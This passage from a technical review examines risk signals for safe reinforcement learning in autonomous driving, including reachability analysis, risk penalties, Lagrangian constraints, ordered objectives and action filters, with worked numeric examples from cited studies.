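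All these numbers are risk scores, not collision counts, and they come from the same formula the policies were trained to minimize, so a policy could score well partly by exploiting errors in the formula. The team also ran a partly independent check, counting moments when the time to collision was below two seconds and the risk to others was above 0.25. These moments were common under the ordinary reward and almost absent under the full method.

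### States from which a crash is unavoidable

Reachability analysis looks for the states from which no driver could avoid a crash, whereas a cost critic estimates what the current policy will do. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) includes a simple version of this test. It inserts hazards into a car's path and counts a case as unavoidable if no constant braking rate up to 8 m/s² prevents an at-fault collision within four seconds. When the hazard was half a second away, 22% of cases in one dataset and 28% in another were unavoidable, but none were at longer look-ahead times.

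That test covers only braking, but a car that can no longer stop in time may still be able to steer around an obstacle. On a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, a car can brake or accelerate sideways at about 2.9 m/s². At 15 m/s, it needs 38 metres to stop. Moving three metres sideways takes about 1.4 seconds, or 21 metres of road. A car 30 metres from an obstacle therefore can't stop in time but could still steer around it, provided that the car does not spin.

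*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* makes this exact. It starts from a function h(x) that is negative when the state x is safe and positive when it is unsafe. The value V(x) is the highest h that the car will encounter over a fixed period if it drives as well as possible and disturbances, such as an uneven road surface, are as unfavourable as possible. If V(x) is positive, some disturbance will make the car unsafe however it drives. The states where V is positive form the *backward reachable tube*, and all others form the safe set.

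*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds h from two parts. One measures the overlap or separation between the rectangles representing the car and the obstacle. The other measures how close the car is to losing stability, because a car that avoids the obstacle but skids is still unsafe. The function h is a smooth maximum of the two, so it becomes positive if either clearly exceeds its safe limit.

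Solving for V exactly requires a grid over all possible states. Their problem has six variables, and 50 grid points for each would give more than 15 billion cells. The team therefore trained a network with the target

target = (1 − γ) × h + γ × max(h, next V)

An ordinary cost critic adds up future costs, whereas this one estimates the worst value h will reach. If h is −0.5 now and V at the next state is 0.2, the target with γ = 0.99 is 0.193. The present state is safe, but its value is positive because the car cannot avoid an unsafe state later.

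Five professional drivers provided the training data by making more than 300 avoidance runs in a production car. Mirroring and shifting the recordings produced about 4.4 million samples. About 35% of these belonged to collision trajectories, so dangerous states were far more common than in ordinary driving. The fitting method gave extra weight to the safer actions in the data to approximate the best possible response. However, the target uses only the disturbances that occurred in the recordings, so the learned set does not guarantee safety against worse disturbances.

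As expected, the learned unsafe region grew mainly in front of the obstacle as speed rose from 10 to 15 m/s, and it became lopsided when the car was already turned to one side. Jiang and colleagues used V as a cost that is zero inside the safe set and rises to 1 outside it. This cost starts only when, by the network's estimate, escape is no longer guaranteed. An earlier warning has to come from a cost critic that predicts the car will leave the safe set, or from a cost that starts at a small negative value of V.

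In simulation, each policy had to steer around a stationary obstacle on a slippery road and return to its lane. The researchers compared a policy with the reachability cost to one that used the current value of h as its cost, with ten random seeds for each. Both avoided the obstacle in every run. The policy with the reachability cost completed the whole manoeuvre in all ten runs, and the other did so in seven. Looking ahead improved the recovery after the swerve, but the experiment does not show whether it reduces collisions.

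The team also tested the policy in a real car at about 15 m/s with electronic stability control switched off. Compared with a conventional planner and controller, it reduced the peak sideways speed from 1.24 to 0.67 m/s and the peak steering angle from 11.3 to 5.0 degrees. This was a single comparison, and the obstacle was stationary. Moving traffic would add the positions and speeds of other road users to the state, and their possible actions to the disturbances. Assuming that those road users might do anything would make almost every state in dense traffic count as unsafe.

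### Risk scores from camera images

The signals so far need positions, speeds or experience of crashes. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tries to obtain a warning directly from a camera image, using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. At each step, CLIP compares the image with descriptions of danger and of safe driving. The difference between the two matches, m, gives a danger score:

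P(dangerous) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(m − c)))

where s sets how sharply the score reacts and c is the neutral point. With s = 100 and c = 0.01 (illustrative values), a difference of 0.03 gives a score of 0.88. The researchers keep CLIP unchanged, so the method needs no labelled driving data.

The method was applied to a racing simulator in which the car incurs a cost only when it touches a barrier. The danger score was supposed to rise as the car approached the barrier, tightening the safety constraint before any contact.

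A later paper on the same method, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), tested this assumption on the racing task and found that no CLIP signal rose before collisions and that the image term had a negligible effect on the constraint. In dense traffic in the MetaDrive simulator, the full method still reduced the rate of catastrophic outcomes from 31.6% to 19.4%. But it also used CLIP scores to adjust the reward, so this reduction is not evidence that the signal predicts collisions. A team that uses such a score should plot it over the last few seconds before recorded crashes and compare it with the same plot for safe driving.

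A network trained on crashes is more likely to learn what precedes them. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) trains a video detector on simulated collisions and adds it to existing driving models. Training uses multiple instance learning, in which each clip has a single label and the network has to learn which moments account for it. The paper also assembles a set of real dashcam videos to test whether the detector works outside the simulator.

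### Warning time, false alarms and cost

The table compares the signals in the forms described above. The entries on false alarms are judgments based on how each signal works, since none of the studies compares all of them on the same traffic.

| Signal | Warning time | False alarms and misses | Model needed | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | none | no false alarms, misses all near misses | none | negligible |
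| Time to collision | seconds, but only once the paths converge | misses close following and narrow passes | constant speed and course | very low |
| RSS distance | before the gap starts to close | many false alarms in dense traffic | response time and braking limits | very low |
| Ellipsoid field | set by the radii | depends on hand-picked shapes | desired clearances | low |
| Forecast probability | two to five seconds in the examples | misses behaviour that is rare in the data | traffic forecaster | high with many road users |
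| Cost critic | limited by the discount factor | misses crashes unlike those in training | none | one small network |
| Reachability | up to the last chance to escape | few if the learned set is accurate | vehicle dynamics or recorded emergencies | heavy training, then one small network |
| Image score | not shown for CLIP | may react to appearance instead of danger | pretrained image network | one large network per frame |

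Earlier warnings usually mean more false alarms. Suppose one episode in a thousand ends in a crash, and an alarm goes off in 95% of crash episodes and 5% of the rest. A thousand episodes will then produce about 51 alarms, and only about one of them will precede a crash. Some of the other 50 may mark real near misses that deserve a penalty, but penalizing the rest teaches the policy to slow down for no reason.

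*Predict and Resist* (2025) trains an actor-critic learner to decide when to raise an alert, with rewards that depend on the timing so that it balances early detection against reliability. The paper reports earlier warnings on three accident datasets, and stable performance with noise added to the input. Stability under noise matters for any signal developed in a simulator, where positions and speeds are exact. With a gap of 20 metres and a true closing speed of 1 m/s, an error of 1 m/s in the measured speed can change the time to collision from 20 seconds to 10 or to infinity.

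For a first system, RSS distance and time to collision are a sensible pair, because they take almost no computation and RSS distance catches the close following that time to collision misses. Once training has produced enough crashes or near misses, a cost critic can also learn dangers that neither formula describes.

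## Using the risk signal in training

A risk signal affects the policy only once the designer builds it into the training objective. The designer can subtract it from the reward at every step or limit its expected total. The designer can also rank safety above progress, so that the policy selects for progress only among actions with acceptable risk.

### A risk penalty at every step

Adding a penalty changes one line of the reward function and leaves the learning algorithm as it was:

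reward = other terms − w_risk × risk signal

The designer chooses the risk signal, its weight, and how to combine the risks from several road users. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm and colleagues count only the road user with the highest risk, so the small risks from ten distant cars cannot add up to the risk from one dangerous car. They derived most of the weights from a ranking of the reward terms, but tuned the weight for crashes and other events that end an episode by experiment.

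They tested the reward in CARLA at intersections without traffic lights. The car had a camera and a laser scanner. Its policy, a deep Q-network (DQN), chose a target speed and a position in the lane by estimating the return of every available action and taking the best. They trained it on seven intersections and tested it on three others. The table gives the share of test episodes that ended in a collision, with the share that ended off the road in brackets. Traffic is given as a fraction of the maximum the scenario allows.

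| Traffic | Progress and traffic rules | Plus driving style and comfort | Plus risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.5% (23.2%) | 35.5% (0.2%) | 19.6% (7.3%) |
| 0.75 | 55.6% (17.7%) | 53.9% (0.1%) | 30.5% (8.9%) |
| 1.0 | 61.9% (16.7%) | 62.7% (0.0%) | 38.8% (12.8%) |

The paper's main result is that collisions fell by 21% on average. That figure matches the drop in percentage points against the middle column, from an average of 50.7% to 29.6%, which is a relative drop of about 42%. The car's average speed stayed within about 0.2 m/s of the baseline's at every traffic level, so the drop did not come from driving much more slowly.

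However, road departures rose from almost zero to an average of 9.7%. The share of episodes that ended in a collision or a road departure fell by only 11.5 points, about half the drop in collisions alone. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the departures as a necessary trade-off between keeping a distance and finishing the route. They don't report how many training runs they did, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

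### How a risk penalty can favour the more dangerous policy

Adding terms to a reward to guide learning is called *reward shaping*. Its main hazard is that the learner maximizes the shaped reward, and the policy that is best by that measure may not be the one the designer wanted. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist quickly or slowly, with the same progress either way (the numbers are illustrative):

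| | Quick pass | Slow pass |
|---|---|---|
| Steps near the cyclist | 20 | 50 |
| Risk score per step | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Episodes with a collision | 2% | 1% |
| Average collision penalty, at 50 per crash | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Risk penalty, at a weight of 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Total penalty | 5.0 | 5.5 |

With the collision penalty alone, the slow pass has the higher return. Adding the risk penalty gives the quick pass the higher return, even though it causes twice as many collisions. The risk score is correctly higher at each moment of the quick pass, but the penalty is summed over time, and the slow pass takes longer.

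A risk penalty can also make a car too cautious. In the reward used by Abouelazm and colleagues, the risk penalty can cancel the progress reward, so waiting outside the intersection can score better than entering it. This did not happen in their tests, where none of the risk-aware policy's episodes timed out, probably because the bonus for reaching the goal was large enough.

A falling collision rate can mislead. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on a weighted sum that penalized both collisions and a short time to collision. The policy seemed to improve partway through training, but videos showed that the car had learned to stop abruptly in the middle of the road and wait until all the traffic had cleared.

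One form of shaping cannot change which policy is best. Instead of penalizing the risk, the designer penalizes its increase:

extra reward = w × (risk now − γ × risk at the next step)

The risk counts as zero once the episode has ended. The discounted sum of these terms is therefore w × (risk at the start), because all the later risks cancel. This total is the same for every policy that starts in the same situation, so adding the terms does not change how the policies rank. The learner still gets an early warning, because it is penalized as soon as the risk rises.

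A near miss therefore doesn't lower the total reward, since the car regains the lost points as the danger passes. This form of penalty suits a designer who cares only about collisions and wants the policy to learn faster. If the designer considers near misses bad in themselves, the penalty has to change which policy is best, and the designer then has to check that the new policy is an improvement.

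That check has to use collision counts, not the shaped return. Abouelazm and colleagues also report that their full reward gave the highest cumulative reward, 0.78 against 0.21 in the lightest traffic. The two numbers are on different scales if they scored each policy by its own reward, and the comparison favours the full-reward policy if they scored both by the full reward, since only that policy had trained on it. Counts of collisions and road departures avoid both problems.

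### Raising the weight on a schedule

A heavy penalty at the start of training can leave the car parked, so some designers begin with a light one and raise it. Qiu and colleagues do this with the collision penalty in their highway self-play. The simplest schedule is a straight line:

w = w_start + (w_end − w_start) × min(1, steps so far / length of the ramp)

With a start of 2, an end of 20 and a ramp of 10 million steps, the weight is 11 after 5 million steps.

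Returns computed with different collision penalty weights are not comparable, so the plotted return can fall as the weight increases even if the driving has not changed. The critic also needs time to adjust, because it learned its estimates under lighter penalties. If the learner stores past experience, it should store the collision signal separately and apply the current weight when it samples. Otherwise, it will keep training on outdated penalties.

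A schedule raises the weight according to the number of training steps, not how often the car crashes, so the weight rises even if the policy learns more slowly than expected. After the ramp, the weight is fixed again and the collision rate can drift as before.

### A weight that responds to the measured cost

The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight according to the cost. It combines the reward, the cost and the cost limit d in one expression:

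L = J_progress − λ × (expected total cost − d), with λ ≥ 0

The policy is trained to make L as large as possible, while the multiplier λ moves in the direction that makes L smaller. If the cost is above the limit, a larger λ lowers L, so λ rises. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls, but never below zero. Training repeats four steps:

1. Drive a batch of episodes with the current policy, and record reward and cost separately.
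2. Train one critic on the reward and another on the cost.
3. Make an action more likely if it did better than expected on reward minus λ times cost.
4. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − limit)).

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. With a limit of 0.01, a measured cost of 0.05 and η = 5, λ rises by 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. If the next batch has a cost of 0.01, λ does not change, and if it has a cost of 0.002, λ falls by 0.04. Many implementations also divide the combined score in step 3 by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier does not make the policy change too abruptly.

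Between updates to the multiplier, the learner still maximizes a weighted sum, but nobody has to guess the weight in advance or correct it when the traffic or the policy changes. In the speed model from the section on fixed weights, a weight of 20 gave a collision rate of 1.6%, and holding the rate at 1% required a weight of 25. A multiplier that started at 20 would move towards 25 automatically.

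### Lag, overshoot and noise

With η = 5, the multiplier in that example rises by less than 0.03 at the first update and takes about 350 updates to reach 24, even if the policy adapts perfectly each time. *BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 200,000 steps, nearly three hours of simulated driving, before each update, so its whole training run of 4 million steps contained only 20 updates of the multipliers.

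A larger step size shortens the lag but makes overshoot more likely. Suppose the measured cost over five batches is 0.05, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.004. With the same limit and step size, a multiplier that starts at zero goes to 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.47. It peaks just as the cost reaches the limit, so it keeps making the policy more cautious than necessary. Later it falls too far, the car speeds up, and the cost exceeds the limit again.

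The multiplier also rises faster than it falls. A contact cost cannot go below zero, so with a limit of 0.01 and η = 5, λ can fall by at most 0.05 per update. If an untrained policy crashes in half its episodes for ten updates, λ rises by 24.5, and reversing that increase would take 490 updates without any contact. During that time, the car may barely move. Designers can avoid this by capping λ or by starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

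Training can also oscillate because of the trade-off itself. In the earlier example of a fast policy with 4% collisions and a slow one with none, no fixed weight selected a policy with 2%. With a 2% limit, the multiplier stays near 12.5 and training can alternate between the two policies. The collision rate then averages 2% over training, but the policy the team saves at the end has a rate of either 4% or 0%.

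The measured collision rate is also noisy. At a true rate of 1%, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains ten collisions on average, give or take three. At 0.1%, it contains one on average and often none. A graded risk score varies less from batch to batch than a count of rare collisions, so it is easier to keep below a limit.

### Limits that hold only on average

Suppose the car crashes in half of the 1% of episodes that pass through an awkward junction, and in 0.5% of all other episodes. The overall crash rate is just under 1%, so the policy meets a limit of 0.01. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher et al., 2024) criticizes the standard constrained problem for allowing this, and proposes keeping the expected future cost below the limit in every situation the policy can reach. In principle, this requires a separate multiplier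 for each situation.

The constraint applies to what the current policy is likely to do next, which makes it different from a rule that forbids risky places. For example, two cars that meet in a narrow passage have to negotiate, so entering is always riskier than waiting outside. A ban on risky states would keep the car out for good, but under this constraint the car may enter once it has learned to negotiate safely. The method does not solve this stricter problem exactly, but it raises the weight on cost wherever a critic predicts danger, as described later in this section.

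### Choosing the limit

If the cost counts crashes, its limit can be calculated from a target crash rate. If each episode covers half a kilometre and the target is one crash per 1,000 km, the limit is 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.0005 crashes per episode. At that rate, crashes are too rare for a batch of 1,000 episodes to show whether the policy is within the limit.

A risk score is easier to measure than a collision rate, but it has no obvious limit. The designer can calculate the score for a reference driver whose safety is acceptable and use that as the limit. Otherwise, the designer has to train at several limits, count the collisions at each, and choose the loosest limit that meets the collision target. This resembles searching for a penalty weight. The relation between score and collisions may also change with the traffic.

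Lian and colleagues limit both collisions and accumulated risk scores. They assign each collision a cost of 50 and set a limit of 0.1 for each of three road users around the car. If the learner adds up costs without discounting, as their update implies, this limit allows an average of one collision per 500 episodes with each road user. They limit the accumulated risk scores to 100, 20 and 20, but these limits can't be translated directly into numbers of crashes.

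### Predicted risk as the constrained quantity

*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sets a limit on predicted risk. Several neural networks predict the next traffic situation and its cost. The first round of predictions ignores how drivers react to each other. A further round uses the first as input, so it can include reactions such as a driver braking because another is about to merge.

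The risk score is 0.9 × predicted cost + 0.1 × uncertainty, with both scaled to between 0 and 1. For example, a predicted cost of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.8 give a score of 0.35. The uncertainty combines the randomness each network predicts with the disagreement between networks, and it grows when nearby cars travel at very different speeds. The method predicts fewer steps ahead when the forecast is uncertain. A multiplier keeps the average score within a limit of 0.5.

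The researchers trained each method with five random seeds in a traffic simulator. The table shows test collision rates on two tasks and the number of collisions during 2,000 training episodes on the longer task. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and FNI-RL is an earlier safety method that also forecasts traffic.

| Method | Two traffic lights, dense traffic | Long mixed route | Training collisions, long route |
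|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 26% | 24% | 556 |
| SAC with a cost limit | 21% | 17% | 454 |
| FNI-RL | 9% | 12% | 340 |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 3% | 5% | 284 |
| Hand-written driving rules | 3% | 32% | – |

A plain limit on collisions and red-light violations helped somewhat, and Hu and colleagues' method, which uses forecasts, did much better. But they did not test their method without the risk constraint, so the constraint's contribution is unknown. The constraint may seldom have been active, because an average predicted cost near 0.5 would mean a very dangerous car. Their learner also subtracts the cost from the reward and gives unsafe steps a large negative value. In testing, it adds random noise to actions whose forecast risk is too high, so it is partly an action filter.

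Removing the rounds of reasoning about other drivers raised the collision rate late in training from 6% to about 11%. Removing the variable look-ahead as well raised it to about 13.5%. Better forecasts therefore reduced collisions on that route, regardless of how much the constraint itself contributed.

### Several constraints that conflict

A single limit on all collisions can hide which road user is in danger, but separate limits can conflict. Lian and colleagues built a scene in the CARLA simulator with a cyclist who may run a red light, a car following one metre behind, and another car alongside. Braking protects the cyclist but risks a rear-end collision. If the two constraints have equal multipliers and push the policy equally hard in opposite directions, they cancel and the policy learns nothing from either. The researchers found that some pairs of constraints often pushed an ordinary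 Lagrangian learner in conflicting directions.

Their remedy multiplies each λ by a second weight that changes at every step:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ln λ + priority + 3 × danger)))

The priority is fixed at 0 for the cyclist, −1.5 for the car alongside and −2 for the car behind. The danger term is mostly the cost critic's estimate of how much worse the action is than the policy's usual behaviour. If λ is 1 for both the cyclist and the car behind, and the danger term is 0.5 for the cyclist and 0 for the car, their weights are 0.82 and 0.12. The cyclist then counts about seven times as much as the car, so the two no longer cancel.

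Every learner's reward in the comparison already included a risk penalty at each step and a penalty of 100 for a collision. The experiment is therefore useful for comparing a dense penalty alone with the same penalty plus a constraint. The table gives the share of about 100 test episodes that had a collision.

| Learner | All collisions | With the cyclist | With the car behind | With the car alongside |
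|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 44% | 36% | 0% | 8% |
| PPO with ordinary multipliers | 23% | 16% | 6% | 1% |
| PPO with changing priorities | 9% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Ordinary multipliers roughly halved the collision rate but also reduced the average speed from 14.2 to 11.2 km/h. With changing priorities, the average speed was 13.3 km/h, but the ride was less smooth. With about 100 episodes per learner, the true collision rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 16% for changing priorities and from 16% to 32% for ordinary multipliers. All the tests took place at one intersection.

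The fixed priorities account for much of the gain. When Lian and colleagues gave all three road users the same priority, collisions rose to 18% and collisions with the cyclist to 9%. The designer again has to choose numbers for how much each kind of collision matters relative to the others. The final policy did better than every competitor, but under the reading of the limits given above, it still collided with each road user 10 to 20 times as often as its limits allowed.

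### Comparing safety before progress

Ranking safety above progress removes the need to weight one against the other. The learner trains a separate critic for each objective. At every step, the policy keeps the actions that are nearly as good as the safest one, then chooses among them by the next objective. Li and Czarnecki applied this approach to driving using deep networks, building on a 1998 method for small problems.

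Their rule keeps an action if its safety value is within a set tolerance of the best. Suppose the safety values are −0.05 for braking, −0.12 for holding speed and −0.40 for accelerating. With a tolerance of 0.2, the policy rules out accelerating and holds its speed, because that makes more progress than braking. With no tolerance, it would always brake, even though the difference between braking and holding speed may be only an error in the critic. At least one action always remains, because the rule compares each action with the best one.

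The tolerance applies to each decision, so small losses in safety value can add up. Li and Czarnecki show that the total loss can be as large as the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. With a tolerance of 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 20, while the penalty for a collision is only 1, so the ordering gives no useful guarantee about the collision rate.

The policy ranked valid lane changes first, then safety, then traffic rules, then comfort and speed. Simple hand-written rules covered lane-change validity, comfort and speed. In 1,000 random episodes at a crossing of a major and a minor road, the policy collided in 10.9% of episodes, compared with 32.9% for a policy that used a weighted sum of the same rewards. A version that estimated the danger from each surrounding vehicle separately, and used the worst estimate, collided in 3.6% of episodes at the crossing and 3.5% on a roundabout it was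 not trained on.

The researchers tried several weightings for the sum and found none that did much better, but they accept that a good one might exist. They also did some tuning of the ordered method, adjusting its tolerance by hand after training.

### Quantile dominance

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm and colleagues extend the ordering to noisier estimates and more objectives. They rank collisions and road departures first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. For each objective, a network predicts the distribution of possible returns as a set of quantiles. The 10% quantile, for example, is the value that the return falls below in 10% of cases.

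*Quantile dominance* is their rule for comparing two actions on one objective. They put the values on a common scale, find the best value at each quantile across all actions, and measure how far each action falls short on average. One action dominates another if its average shortfall is smaller by more than a tolerance ε. Here are three actions with illustrative safety values:

| Action | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Average shortfall |
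|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Follow | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Overtake | −2.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Best at each quantile | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |

With ε = 0.2, braking and following both dominate overtaking, because their shortfall is 0.4 smaller. Neither dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on the next objective. Overtaking stays excluded, however well it scores on lower objectives. The same restriction applies in training. The progress critic bootstraps only from actions that remain after the higher objectives are applied, so its estimates do not include progress from manoeuvres that the policy will never choose.

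The printed formula for quantile dominance depends only on averages, although Abouelazm and colleagues present it as a comparison of whole distributions. No action can exceed the best value at any quantile, so an action's average shortfall is the average of the best values minus the action's own average. When the rule subtracts one shortfall from another, the best values cancel, leaving only the difference between the two actions' averages. In the table, braking averages 0.2 and overtaking −0.2, and the difference is the same 0.4. The formula therefore penalizes a small chance of disaster only through its effect on the action's average.

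The results support the ordering more strongly than they support the method of comparing distributions. The researchers trained each method with three random seeds on intersections like those in their earlier work. The table gives the collision rate per episode at three traffic levels.

| Method | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 24.8% | 47.2% | 53.8% |
| Separate critics, values averaged | 40.3% | 61.7% | 60.4% |
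| Ordered, ε = 0.4 | 21.7% | 40.3% | 51.2% |
| Ordered, ε = 0.2 | 17.5% | 31.4% | 35.3% |
| Ordered only when choosing actions, ε = 0.2 | 13.6% | 27.7% | 33.5% |

Separate critics did not help while the policy still averaged their values. The ordering helped, but in the densest traffic it was barely better than the weighted sum until the team tightened the tolerance, so the tolerance needs to be tuned as carefully as a weight. The version in the last row had the fewest collisions, but the team prefers the one above it, which left the road less often and completed more episodes in dense traffic.

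They also tried to rank actions by their worst cases or by a mix of average and spread. Both did worse than quantile dominance at the same tolerance. In the densest traffic, their collision rates were 73.8% and 61.6%, compared with 51.2% for quantile dominance. A likely reason is that an average is easier to estimate than the rare worst cases.

The ordered policy does not clearly beat the best policy trained with a dense penalty. The risk-aware DQN from the same group's earlier paper collided in 19.6%, 30.5% and 38.8% of episodes at the same traffic levels, close to the ordered policy's 17.5%, 31.4% and 35.3%. The learners and reward terms differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the choice of learner can matter as much as the ordering.

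### A tuned weighted sum as the competitor

A weighted sum looks worse than it should if its weights are poorly tuned, so Zhou and colleagues searched over the weights before comparing the sum with other methods. In their first task, a simulated four-legged robot (the "ant") had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing.

Recovery RL, a competing method, trains a second policy only to avoid violations and switches to it when a critic predicts too much risk. The researchers' method, *objective suppression*, builds on this by changing how both policies are trained. It multiplies the task reward's influence by e^(−κ × predicted cost) and weights each cost by its predicted size. With κ = 3, a predicted cost of 0.01 leaves 97% of the reward's influence, while a predicted cost of 0.5 leaves 22%. Safety's influence relative to reward is therefore more than 200 times as large in the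 dangerous situation as in the safe one, whereas a fixed weight would treat both situations the same.

| Ant task, five seeds | Task reward | Collisions | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned weighted sum | 1,134 | 69.7 | 0.39 |
| Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.5 | 0.42 |
| Objective suppression, κ = 3 | 1,215 | 4.4 | 0.43 |
| Objective suppression, κ = 1 | 1,176 | 2.9 | 0.54 |

The weighted sum had more than ten times as many collisions as Recovery RL and also earned less reward, so favouring speed over safety cannot explain the difference. Some other weighting that the search missed might have done better. Objective suppression is also sensitive to a setting, κ. A larger κ suppresses the reward more strongly, but the robot collided more often with κ = 3 than with κ = 1.

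The second task used driving scenarios in CARLA, with three seeds:

| Driving task | Task reward | Collisions | Lane departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned weighted sum | 159 | 0.55 | 63 |
| Recovery RL | 125 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Objective suppression | 83 | 0.08 | 13 |

In the driving task, each reduction in collisions came with less progress. Zhou and colleagues call the loss of reward small, but objective suppression earned two-thirds as much reward as Recovery RL and about half as much as the weighted sum. A heavier collision weight might have moved the weighted sum towards the same result. The driving task, unlike the ant task, therefore does not show that the weighted sum was the problem.

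The team, which includes engineers from the self-driving company Nuro, also tested a variant on driving data from thousands of real miles. Compared with Recovery RL alone, the variant reduced harsh braking by 38% and the car travelled further, but the collision rate fell by only 2%, compared with two thirds in CARLA. The team then deployed the variant on real vehicles and reports similar performance, but gives no collision figures.

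### When each approach fits

A dense penalty is a sensible first step when a team has a working learner, a risk signal that is easy to compute and no crash rate it must meet. There is reasonable evidence for it at intersections, and it needs no second critic. The team should plot the risk term separately from the rest of the reward, alongside collisions, road departures and time spent standing still. If the risk term improves but collisions do not, the policy has learned to lower the penalty without driving more safely.

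A constraint fits when someone outside the training team has set an acceptable level of risk, or when the traffic changes so much that a fixed weight would need constant retuning. It requires enough episodes to measure the risk. A multiplier that keeps rising after the policy has stopped improving suggests that the policy cannot meet the limit or that the risk signal produces false alarms. A multiplier that stays at zero means the constraint has no effect on the policy. The team should also measure risk separately for each road user and junction type, since the average can hide a high risk for one of them. They should test the saved policy instead of relying on averages from training.

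Ordered objectives suit policies that choose from a short list of actions, where the designer can rank the aims but cannot say how much progress would offset a collision. Recording how many actions pass the safety comparison helps in checking the tolerance. If only one usually passes, progress has no influence and the car may stop moving, while a tolerance that lets nearly all of them pass is too loose for safety to matter. The team still has to count crashes to measure the collision rate, because neither the ranking nor the tolerance sets it.

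## Blocking unsafe actions outside the learned policy

The training methods described so far lower a policy's average risk, but they do not cap the risk of any single action. An *action filter*, a component outside the learned policy, sets such a cap by blocking or replacing actions it classifies as unsafe. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) argues that some such component is necessary because a reward alone cannot keep the accident rate very low.

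### The rare-accident argument

Their argument has five steps:

1. The learner maximizes the average return over many episodes.
2. An episode without an accident returns between −1 and 1, and an accident returns −r.
3. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the average by p × r. When this product is tiny, a reckless policy that completes more overtaking manoeuvres can score better than a careful one. Holding the accident probability at p therefore requires a penalty far above 1/p.
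4. The variance of the return is then about p × r², which is larger than r itself.
5. The learner sees only one accident in every 1/p episodes on average, so it needs at least that many episodes.

Suppose the target is one accident in a billion episodes and the penalty is 10 billion points. Accidents then lower the average return by 10 points per episode. The variance of the return is about 100 billion, which gives a standard deviation of about 316,000 points, although the returns of accident-free episodes differ by at most 2. Learning algorithms usually reduce such noise by subtracting a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

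The main obstacle is the rarity of accidents, because the size of the penalty cancels out when we calculate how many episodes the learner needs. Suppose the last bit of caution reduces progress by only 0.001 points per episode. A penalty of one million is then enough to balance that loss, since 10⁻⁹ × 10⁶ = 0.001, and the variance falls to 1,000. But the learner now has to detect a difference of 0.001 points, which takes about 1,000 / 0.001², or one billion, episodes. With the penalty of 10 billion, it has to detect a difference of 10 points, which takes about 10¹¹ / 10², or again one billion, episodes.

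### What dense risk signals change

A risk signal that responds to near misses gives the learner evidence far more often than accidents do. If one near miss in 10,000 ends in an accident, a policy with one accident per billion episodes has a near miss every 100,000 episodes on average. The learner does not have to wait for accidents, so the fifth step no longer holds as stated. The penalty can also be much smaller, which reduces the variance.

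Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, assume that ordinary driving adds noise to the estimated policy update but contributes nothing to it on average. If one sample in a million is safety-critical, ignoring the others can then cut the estimate's variance by a factor of a million. They stress that the critical samples must include near misses as well as crashes, because the learner has to compare manoeuvres that failed with ones that worked. However, the estimate still averages over every sample collected, so researchers must either simulate the uneventful driving or find a way to generate critical situations directly.

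Dense signals make it practical to learn careful driving, but they don't guarantee safety. The learner minimizes a risk score instead of accidents, and only accidents can confirm that the two are correlated at very low rates. Training also still averages the score, which can hide a disastrous action in an unusual situation.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split the driving policy in two. The learned part chooses what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. A planner that involves no learning then considers only paths that stay on the road and away from the predicted positions of other vehicles, and picks the one that best fits the Desires.

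They demonstrated the design on a double merge, where traffic from two roads crosses over within a short stretch, but gave no collision rate. The paths in their experiment cover only one second. A car travelling at 16 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 2.7 seconds to stop, so a path can satisfy the hard constraints and still lead to an unavoidable crash. The constraints also depend on predictions of how other vehicles will move, so the guarantee fails when a prediction is wrong.

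### One step of an action filter

The planner of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues builds a safe path itself. Many later systems leave the choice of action to the policy and check it afterwards. At each step, such a filter works as follows:

1. The policy ranks the available actions.
2. A risk model estimates the probability of a crash after each action.
3. The filter removes every action whose risk exceeds a threshold.
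4. The car carries out the highest-ranked action that remains.
5. If no action remains, the car carries out a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking hard.

For the highway car behind the truck, the estimates could look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

| Action | Policy's estimate of the return | Crash risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 3.1 | 0.04 |
| Move left | 3.0 | 0.002 |
| Hold speed | 2.9 | 0.0008 |
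| Brake | 2.4 | 0.0001 |

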